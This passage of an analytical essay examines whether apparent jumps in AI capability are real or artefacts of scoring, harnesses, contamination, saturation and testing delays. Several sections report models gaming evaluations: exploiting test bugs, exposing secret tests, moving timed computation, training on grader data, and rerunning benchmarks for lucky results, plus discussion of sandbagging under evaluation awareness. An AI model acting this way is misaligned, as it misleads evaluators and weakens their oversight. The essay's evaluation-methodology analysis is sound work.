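A model that improves steadily from 80% to 99% accuracy per step will seem useless for a while and then suddenly competent. By the same formula, a 30% completion rate on AISI's 32-step attack corresponds to about 96.3% accuracy per step and a 60% rate to about 98.4%, so about two more correct steps in every hundred are enough to double the completion rate. The formula is crude, since real steps differ in difficulty and models can repair some of their mistakes. It predicts that the first version of Mythos would get through about 18 steps on average, and AISI observed 22.

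Whether this counts as a measurement error depends on the claim. Someone defending a network cares whether the attack succeeds, so for them a rise in the completion rate from 12% to 82% is a real and very important change. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from a trend in completion rates that the pace of progress has changed. The number of steps completed, which AISI also publishes, is a better measure of pace.

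### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers argued about this effect for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei later collected many more cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. If abilities appear this way, a dangerous one could arrive without warning.

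Wei and colleagues had already recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. Requiring an exact match could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that models assigned increasing probability to the correct answer while their scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because similar jumps appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly.

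In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether apparent jumps can come from how ability is measured. When they scored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same answers showed smooth improvement with model size. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a 100-question test, so they also wrote many more questions and found that even the small models were sometimes completely right.

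Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Over 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. They also created an emergent ability on purpose. They trained image networks whose errors fell smoothly with size, but when they counted an image as reproduced only if its error was below a cut-off, the measured ability jumped suddenly. They claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that real ones are impossible.

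Several later studies found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed partly trained models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Two measures that give partial credit began to rise at the same point in training as plain accuracy. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticised the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to flag possible cases of emergence. The statistic divides the total rise in score by a typical step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, below the cut-off for emergence, even though the last step is plainly a jump.

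Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that fits neither side's original account. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add, varying only the random starting values among models of the same size, and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size, which is normal because training is expensive, sees a jump whenever a model that learned the method follows a smaller one that didn't.

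Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every copy failed, and with more than 20%, every copy did about as well as random guessing or better. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and the split remained when they used a measure with partial credit. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports sharp gains in the probability of the correct word, both during training and across model sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

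Partial-credit scoring is therefore better at exposing a false jump than at confirming a real one. If the jump becomes a smooth rise, the original scoring rule made it look sudden. If it stays sharp, the model may have learned something its predecessor lacked, although a lucky training run is also possible. The studies also compare models by size or stage of training, whereas commercial models differ in their data and training methods as well. An ability that grows smoothly with size can therefore still appear abruptly when models are compared by release date.

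### A better harness or a bigger budget

In Anthropic's kernel task, a model tries to make a small, heavily used piece of code run faster, and its score is the best speed-up it achieves. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the harness therefore raised the score more than switching to the newer Mythos Preview, which reached 399-fold with the standard harness. Anyone who compared only the two standard-harness scores would conclude that the new model was twice as good.

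Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to 40 hours. The old model therefore fell just short of the eight-hour mark with one harness and passed the 40-hour mark with the other. The task is also noisy, since only the best attempt counts, and the even older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold. Mythos still beat Opus 4.6 on all the other research tasks in the same table. Anthropic gives no result for Mythos with the experimental harness, and its speed-up there might have been much higher.

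Tools have a similar effect. ScreenSpot-Pro asks a model to find small buttons and menus in screenshots of professional software.

| Claude model | Without Python tools | With Python tools |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% |

Comparing the old model without tools to the new model with tools gives a misleading gain of 35 points. The gain is 22 points when neither model has tools and 10 when both do.

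Time and computing budgets can hide a jump as well as create one. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, stops each attempt after a fixed time, so a model on a slow server gets less done. Mythos scored 82% on it, about 7 points above the 75.1% that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4 using its own harness. Anthropic then repeated the test with corrected tasks and four-hour limits. Mythos scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3%, a gap of about 17 points. The shorter limit had partly hidden the difference between the models.

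AISI limits the models it tests to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so the measured size of a jump depends on the limit the evaluator picks. The most extreme case so far is probably GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize published two scores for it on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, using a different harness for each.

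The best remedy is to rerun the old model under the new conditions. Anthropic did this after finding a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can consider at once) when they could handle a million. The model that graded its image tests also sometimes produced badly formatted verdicts, which lowered scores, so Anthropic replaced it and reran its older models with the new grader. If it had used the new grader only on Mythos, part of the measured improvement would have come from the grader.

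### Cheating

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests, and in another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

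The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest pace METR had measured, that much progress would take more than a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The choice of scoring rule could therefore determine whether the model looks unremarkable or like the largest leap on record.

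Each of the three rules rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

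METR still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Only the benchmark scores are new evidence. The trend is a sensible starting assumption, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether this model has departed from it. METR also had to let OpenAI review its post before publication, though it says the review did not change its conclusions.

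Evaluators usually have to read transcripts to find this kind of problem. Anthropic found Mythos using two new tricks. When asked to speed up a language model's training, it moved the heavy computation outside the part of the program the test timed. When asked to forecast a series of numbers, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic left such trials out of the final scores and had people check all the best results.

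Some tricks don't clearly break a rule. A user asked Mythos to make some code faster, and after optimising it, Mythos ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, and it recorded 7.473 as a new best. The chance that at least one of 100 repeats falls this far below average is about 90% (own calculation, assuming that the times follow a bell curve). Any score defined as the best of many attempts can be improved this way, which is a good reason to ask for the median.

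### Leaked answers and faulty questions

The answers to public tests end up on the internet and then in training data, which researchers call contamination. It produces a false jump only if the new model benefited more than the old one, which is plausible because newer models usually learn from newer data. If 10% of the problems in a test have leaked, and the newer model has memorised all of them while its predecessor solved half of them without having seen the answers, the score rises by 5 points with no gain in ability.

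Anthropic checked for memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. A Claude model compared every solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it had been memorised. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged as suspicious for any model, which at its reference setting was 8% to 15% of each version. Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6, originally about 10 to 24 points, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Some of the pattern suggested that Mythos had memorised a few of the hardest problems. Anthropic was checking its own product with its own model, so this isn't independent evidence, but the lead persisted however strict the filter was, as long as a reasonable number of problems remained.

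Rewriting the questions is a more direct check for memorization. For CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts, Anthropic found most of the question and answer pairs in its training data. It altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos and two rival models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorization can't have helped much. Questions written after a model's training data ended are an even better check. The 2026 olympiad took place after Mythos's training data ended, so leaked solutions can't explain its 55-point gain.

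Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect and lower scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem in the benchmark but none of these 82 would score roughly 84%. Mythos scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones (own calculation). It may have worked out from the surrounding code what the tests required. It may also have remembered some of the official solutions, since the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Above about 84%, scores probably reflect how well solutions match the official answers more than they reflect programming skill.

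Correcting a test can also create a jump. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. Not all of these errors would have changed a score, but suppose a fifth of the stored answers had been wrong. A model able to solve half the problems would have scored 40% before the correction and 50% after it. As with METR's switch to new tasks, an evaluator has to rescore old models before comparing them with new ones.

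### Choosing which results to show

A company that tests a model on many benchmarks can announce only the best results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one and chance typically moves each comparison by 3 points. On the most favourable of 20 benchmarks, the new model would still appear to have gained between 5 and 6 points. Outside researchers can make the same mistake without intending to mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, each with about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models. This gives researchers some 88,000 combinations in which to find a surprising curve.

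The summary table in the Mythos system card compares the model with Opus 4.6 in 14 rows. The gains range from 1.6 points on a multilingual knowledge test to 55 on the olympiad, with a median of about 15. By reporting only one row, a company could have made the leap look enormous or negligible. The full table is better evidence than any one row because chance is very unlikely to produce gains in all 14, though Anthropic did choose the rows. Anthropic also left out MMMU-Pro, a test with exam questions and images, because many of the images were in the training data and it couldn't estimate the effect. It disclosed this reason, and an evaluator should expect a similar explanation whenever a company drops a benchmark that was in its last report.

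### Which checks to run first

No one seems to have counted how often each of these errors explains an apparent jump, so the last column below is a judgement based on a few cases. The costs are also assumptions.

| Check | Rough cost | How often it explains the jump away |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the error bar | Minutes | Often, if there are fewer than about 50 problems or runs |
| Ask for every result, including the bad ones | An email | Sometimes |
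| Give partial credit | Hours, if the answers were saved | Often explains a sudden start, but not the improvement itself |
| Rerun the old model under the new conditions | Days | Often in part, seldom completely |
| Read the transcripts of the best results | Days | Seldom until recently, now often on long tasks |
| Rewrite questions or use new ones | Days to weeks | Seldom completely |
| Have experts audit the questions | Weeks | Seldom, and it may reveal a hidden jump |

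The first three checks take so little effort that an evaluator should always do them. After that, rerunning the old model is probably the best use of a limited budget. It catches differences in harness, tools, time limits, graders and corrected questions, without anyone having to guess which of them mattered. It doesn't catch cheating or memorised answers, since these are specific to the new model. For a long task with a spectacular result, the evaluator should read the transcripts before any other check that takes days, because a single undetected loophole can distort the result more than all the other errors combined.

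## Jumps that the tests miss

Most of these checks guard against false alarms and do little to prevent a miss, in which a model has improved sharply but its scores barely move. This can happen when a test is too easy for the model, when testers fail to get its best work out of it, when it behaves differently because it recognizes the test, or when outsiders haven't yet been able to test it.

### What a score near the ceiling leaves open

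When a model has nearly solved a test, even a large gain in ability can hardly raise its score. Under the ECI equation, with the same invented slope of 0.15 per ECI point, a model that scores 97% would rise to 99.3% if it gained ten ECI points. Ten points is more than eight months of progress at the recent pace of 14 a year, but on a 100-question test it adds only about two correct answers. Another ten points would add about half an answer.

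Scores near the ceiling are also less informative about a model's capability. The table shows what three results on a 100-question test imply under the same assumptions (own calculation).

| Correct answers | 95% interval for the true score | Capability relative to the test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% to 60% | 3 ECI points below to 3 above |
| 97 | 91% to 99% | 16 to 34 points above |
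| 100 | 96% to 100% | at least 22 points above |

A perfect score sets a minimum but no maximum, so it can't distinguish a model slightly ahead of its predecessor from one far ahead.

METR's task suite came close to this point in early 2026. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, as Lee explains. In January, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even if a model solved all five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be as low as 55% (one-sided 95% bound, own calculation).

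METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval falls inside the one for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which was 5 to 66 hours. Someone who saw only METR's results would have had little reason to suspect a leap, even though Anthropic reported gains on all 14 rows of its own summary table.

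In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), writing as a member of METR's staff, describes how this affected her own forecasts. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, but also that the suite made it very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in that range. She doubts that her colleagues will be able to build software tasks long enough to measure the true horizon through the end of the year.

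In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new METR suite with much longer tasks and, Newsroom America reports, more open-ended ones. But the time a person would need is less certain for longer tasks. Even in the earlier suite, Cotra notes, METR had to guess this time more often for the longest tasks.

To estimate how long a task takes people, METR usually averages the times of those who succeeded and ignores those who failed. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so this error affects the level much more than the trend. The trend could be distorted more if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. Those tasks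 would then seem shorter than they would be for an ordinary professional. The newest models' horizons would be too low, because only those models succeed at the hardest tasks, and this could partly hide an acceleration.

A model that exceeds a test's ceiling does not necessarily exceed it by much. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compares this estimate with data from real work inside AI companies, where models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Some of this gap comes from differences in the tasks and in how people time them. Still, an evaluator who fills in a missing score by extending an old relationship assumes that nothing has changed, which the test was supposed to check.

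### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Failing a rule-out evaluation shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that the model has it. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks this way. A model that failed them probably lacked skills needed to speed up AI research dramatically. Passing was much weaker evidence that a model could do this, because the tasks were well defined and automatically scored, while researchers also have to choose problems and check their own conclusions.

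Anthropic's recent models pass almost all of these tasks. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a language model, and Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up. It fell short only on a task to write a compiler, where it passed 77% of the complex tests and Anthropic treats a 90% pass rate as equivalent to 40 hours of work. Anthropic no longer reports the tasks that have a maximum score, because recent models all do about equally well on them. It acknowledges that the suite no longer provides evidence that its models fall short of the dangerous level.

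Anthropic also looked at the overall trend in capabilities. If capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI systems are probably not speeding up their own development much. But Mythos was above the earlier trend, so this measure couldn't rule out the danger either. Anthropic then relied largely on its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It attributed the unusual gains to causes other than AI-assisted research, but was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

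### Ability that testers fail to draw out

A low score can also result from weak elicitation. Testers use the tools and prompts they have at the time, and users may find better ones months after a model's release. People can then do more with the same model.

Changing the harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's speed-up on Anthropic's kernel task and added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, though both are extreme cases. Cotra gives a broader but less precise example. By early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the tasks were unusually well specified, but the agents still did more than a simple reading of the horizon suggested.

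These examples do not show how quickly better tools arrive, but Anthropic's survey of 18 employees gives a rough idea of what some insiders expected. One thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its harness. The sample is tiny, and Anthropic suspects that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the participants.

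Outside testers often have much less than three months. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, about 15% of the time in the survey question. METR tested the model on five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary.

Developers can help testers make better use of a short testing period. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a guide to setting up its Codex harness, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer refusals. Anthropic uses versions of its models without safeguards in some tests of dangerous capabilities. Without such versions, a model that refuses to attack a computer would get the same score as one that doesn't know how.

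Some safety frameworks set the trigger below the level considered dangerous, to allow for abilities that tests haven't found. Anthropic, for example, intends its threshold for automated AI research to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme. This margin should cover both the gains from better elicitation and the improvement in models before the next test.

Suppose a company considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and tests every three months, and a better harness could double a model's horizon. At METR's fastest measured pace, a doubling every 89 days, horizons also double between tests. The trigger should therefore be at 10 hours, a quarter of the dangerous level. But if progress suddenly became twice as fast, horizons would quadruple between tests. The successor to a model just below the trigger could then reach 80 hours with the better harness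 before anyone tested again. A margin based on the normal pace is too small for such an acceleration, which in this example would require a trigger at 5 hours.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Test environments often contain clues, such as unusually tidy files or an obvious grading program. A model that detects the test might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

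Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but a model may recognize one without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos therefore includes measurements of unspoken awareness, based on activity inside the model. Anthropic's researchers also inhibited the internal representations associated with that awareness. If a score rises when they do this, the original score was probably too low. If it stays the same, the original score is somewhat more credible, though the researchers may have missed some relevant representations.

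A model that recognizes a test may try harder or cheat to raise its score, so recognition alone doesn't make a low score unreliable. To hide a jump, the model must also hold back on nearly every attempt. A model that can solve 80% of the tasks but deliberately fails half the attempts it would otherwise have passed still scores 40%. To score only 4%, it has to fail 95% of them.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a small problem for broad capability indices, which combine many ordinary tasks, but a more serious one for tests of dangerous abilities. The model can more easily recognize a question about weapons as a test, and training may have taught it to avoid helping. A low score on elementary hacking tasks is suspicious if the model writes excellent software, but more believable if it does about as badly on related harmless tasks.

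### The delay before outsiders see a jump

Sometimes outsiders miss a jump only because they don't have the model yet. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April, six weeks later. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in the autumn METR saw the scores of three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. Outsiders may also have tested an earlier version than the one a company finally uses, as METR did when it measured Mythos's time horizon.

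A change in the pace of progress can take much longer to become public. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to around October 2025 but published its finding on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. Anthropic had published smaller estimates during the autumn. Zvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Opus 5.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's later figure of 1.9 was higher because it also covered unreleased models. Better access would have shortened the delay but not eliminated it, since even insiders had to wait for several models to see the change.

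The testing schedule limits how quickly even an evaluator with full access can respond. Suppose a jump happens at a random time between tests, the next test takes two weeks, and review and publication take another week. These times are assumptions, although METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. The resulting delays, in weeks, are as follows (own calculation).

| Interval between tests | If the jump comes just before a test | Average | If the jump comes just after a test |
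|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 3 | 16 | 29 |
| 13 weeks | 3 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 3 | 5 | 7 |

An evaluator that tests every 13 weeks might recognize a jump sooner, but it can only guarantee recognizing one within 16 weeks. If horizons doubled every 89 days, they would grow about 2.4-fold in that time. These figures assume that one test is enough to recognize the jump.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR that found 9 of 12 company safety policies required evaluations at a stated frequency. An outside evaluator that tests only released models must also wait for the company to release them. Even then, METR warns that limited capacity may force it to publish late or skip a release. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic says that six people from METR are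 getting roughly the same access to its offices and researchers as its own employees. That could shorten the wait if it lets them see new models before release.

### Keeping room above the best score

Evaluators should have harder tests ready before the current ones saturate. One biology test used to evaluate Mythos has not saturated. Anthropic ran it with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had already given the task to 57 skilled people. The model has to predict how well RNA sequences perform a function and then design better ones. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Over eight attempts, Mythos's average on both parts of the task was above the 75th percentile of the human participants but below the best person, so a successor could improve considerably before it outscored all of them.

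The evaluator should run both the old and new tests on several models while the old one is still informative, so that nobody mistakes a change of test for a jump. In its February report, METR described its January suite as nearly saturated, so work on a replacement probably needs to start before the current suite is released.

Companies can also test models during training by saving versions at regular intervals and running a small set of tests on each. This would reveal some jumps weeks before the final evaluation. Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use.

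A cheaper signal is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in pretraining, the first stage of training, has improved over time, and that it proposed this as a measure for pacing AI development. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

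A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies can measure perplexity without building a harness or waiting for a model to finish long tasks. But it doesn't show which abilities have improved, and pretraining figures don't include gains from later reinforcement learning. Figures from different companies are also comparable only if they use the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

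Evaluators should report a saturated result as a lower bound. For Mythos, a careful statement would be that the early version METR tested very probably had a time horizon of at least 8.5 hours, and that the suite had too few long tasks to establish a reliable maximum. When evaluators report a failed rule-out test, they should also state the model version, the tools and the time spent on elicitation, because the model may do better under other conditions.

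Analysts who test for a change in the trend also need to use the bounds. If they enter "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 for three successive models that all reached the end of the suite, the fitted line will flatten even if the true horizon doubled each time.

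## Evidence from outside the benchmarks

When models already score near the maximum on a test, an evaluator can still look at what people do with them. If AI systems had suddenly become much better, AI companies should be doing research faster, software firms should be finishing more products, and old mathematical problems should be getting solved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. But all of these signs can have other causes, so they are stronger evidence when they would be hard to produce without a real jump in capability.

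### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

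The index measures the share of work above a line, so a small improvement could have produced this apparent leap if much of the work was already just below that line in February. If AI's contribution to different tasks follows a bell curve, going from 1% to 26% is a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, and another shift of that size would take the index to 85% by February 2027. A straight line through the same two points gives 51% (own calculation). The index is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the underlying ability is improving.

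The mix of tasks may also have changed. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August, and some were probably doing minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. If Claude led one task in 100 in February, and staff then added 34 small tasks that Claude led, Claude's share would rise to 26% even though people still led the same 99 tasks. Weighting tasks by importance would make an index less sensitive to such additions.

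According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the company was assessing its own product. Outsiders could check the index by rating a sample of the same records without knowing which month each came from.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws a much less impressive conclusion from a chart in OpenAI's report. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the results for July alone were similar. If failures are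 independent, a model that succeeds on 86% of tasks would complete a working day of 32 such tasks without help less than 1% of the time.

The two companies' figures are compatible because they treat human help differently. If a model does most of a job but needs one correction, the job can still count as model-led in Anthropic's index, while it is a failure on Naam's reading. Anthropic's measure is better for judging how much AI helps researchers, and Naam's for judging whether it could replace them. The flat success rate in OpenAI's data may also hide some progress, because researchers who trust a model more may give it trickier 15-minute tasks.

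According to Zvi, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### Whether AI is causing the acceleration

AI-attributable acceleration is faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing research, rather than by more people, money or computing power. Infobae reports that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called the number very uncertain. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as an explanation.

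According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, critics of the report point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Both sides could be right. Compute that grows at a constant rate can explain fast progress, but it can't easily explain why progress sped up. However, METR's finding covers only training compute, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

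The most dramatic evidence comes from Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model. The Indian Express reports that they rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, and a trial it ran in 2025 supports this view. In the trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But people may still be bad at estimating how much time AI saves them, which also casts doubt on the productivity survey Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos.

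Suppose that AI really is speeding up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which make research more productive, which produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

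loop strength = return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each round of improvement makes the next one faster if the loop strength is above 1, while the effect of each round fades if it is below 1.

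Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and find that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the loop strength is 1 at 15%, it is about 0.6 at 9% (own calculation).

A loop of 0.6 can still speed up progress a great deal. One improvement leads to another 0.6 as large, then to one 0.36 as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original. The near doubling that METR found is therefore possible without a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, but also finds that the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a normal pace of progress doesn't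 rule out a self-amplifying loop.

The 9% figure is fragile because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI models for research. They also see signs that the effect has been growing. They estimate that it would have to become 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Naam puts the shortfall at 5 to 10 times. A gap of 1.7 times could close within a few model generations, but a tenfold gap probably would not. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work is summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Better data from the companies would help to settle the question, but *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown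 University research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Activity and finished work

Software offers a way to check productivity claims outside the AI companies, but activity is the easiest thing to count. By mid-2026, GitHub, a site that hosts code, was processing 275 million commits (saved changes to code) a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accounted for 4.5% of public commits. Neither figure measures how many programs people finished or used.

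Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why finished work can grow much more slowly than activity. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding makes up 40% of the work behind a release and becomes three times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times as fast (assumed numbers, own calculation). The other 60% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into the same limit, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

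The formula also shows how large gains in code output inside AI companies can produce much smaller gains in overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If we assume that writing code had taken half of their time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double their speed.

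Activity is a weak sign mainly because it rises whenever it gets cheaper. People who can generate code at almost no cost will write longer programs, try more ideas and throw more away, so a price cut could raise activity even if the model hasn't improved. Releases, downloads and sales are harder to produce without useful work, because someone has to decide that a product is good enough to release and a stranger has to want it. But they also take longer. New products may need months to find their users, so flat downloads are only weak evidence against a recent jump.

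In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating, but mostly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Todd also watches the price of compute. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work, and customers should be willing to pay more to rent one. A chip shortage or a rush of investment would also push up prices, so the evaluator would have to check chip deliveries before attributing the rise to better models.

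### Open problems in mathematics

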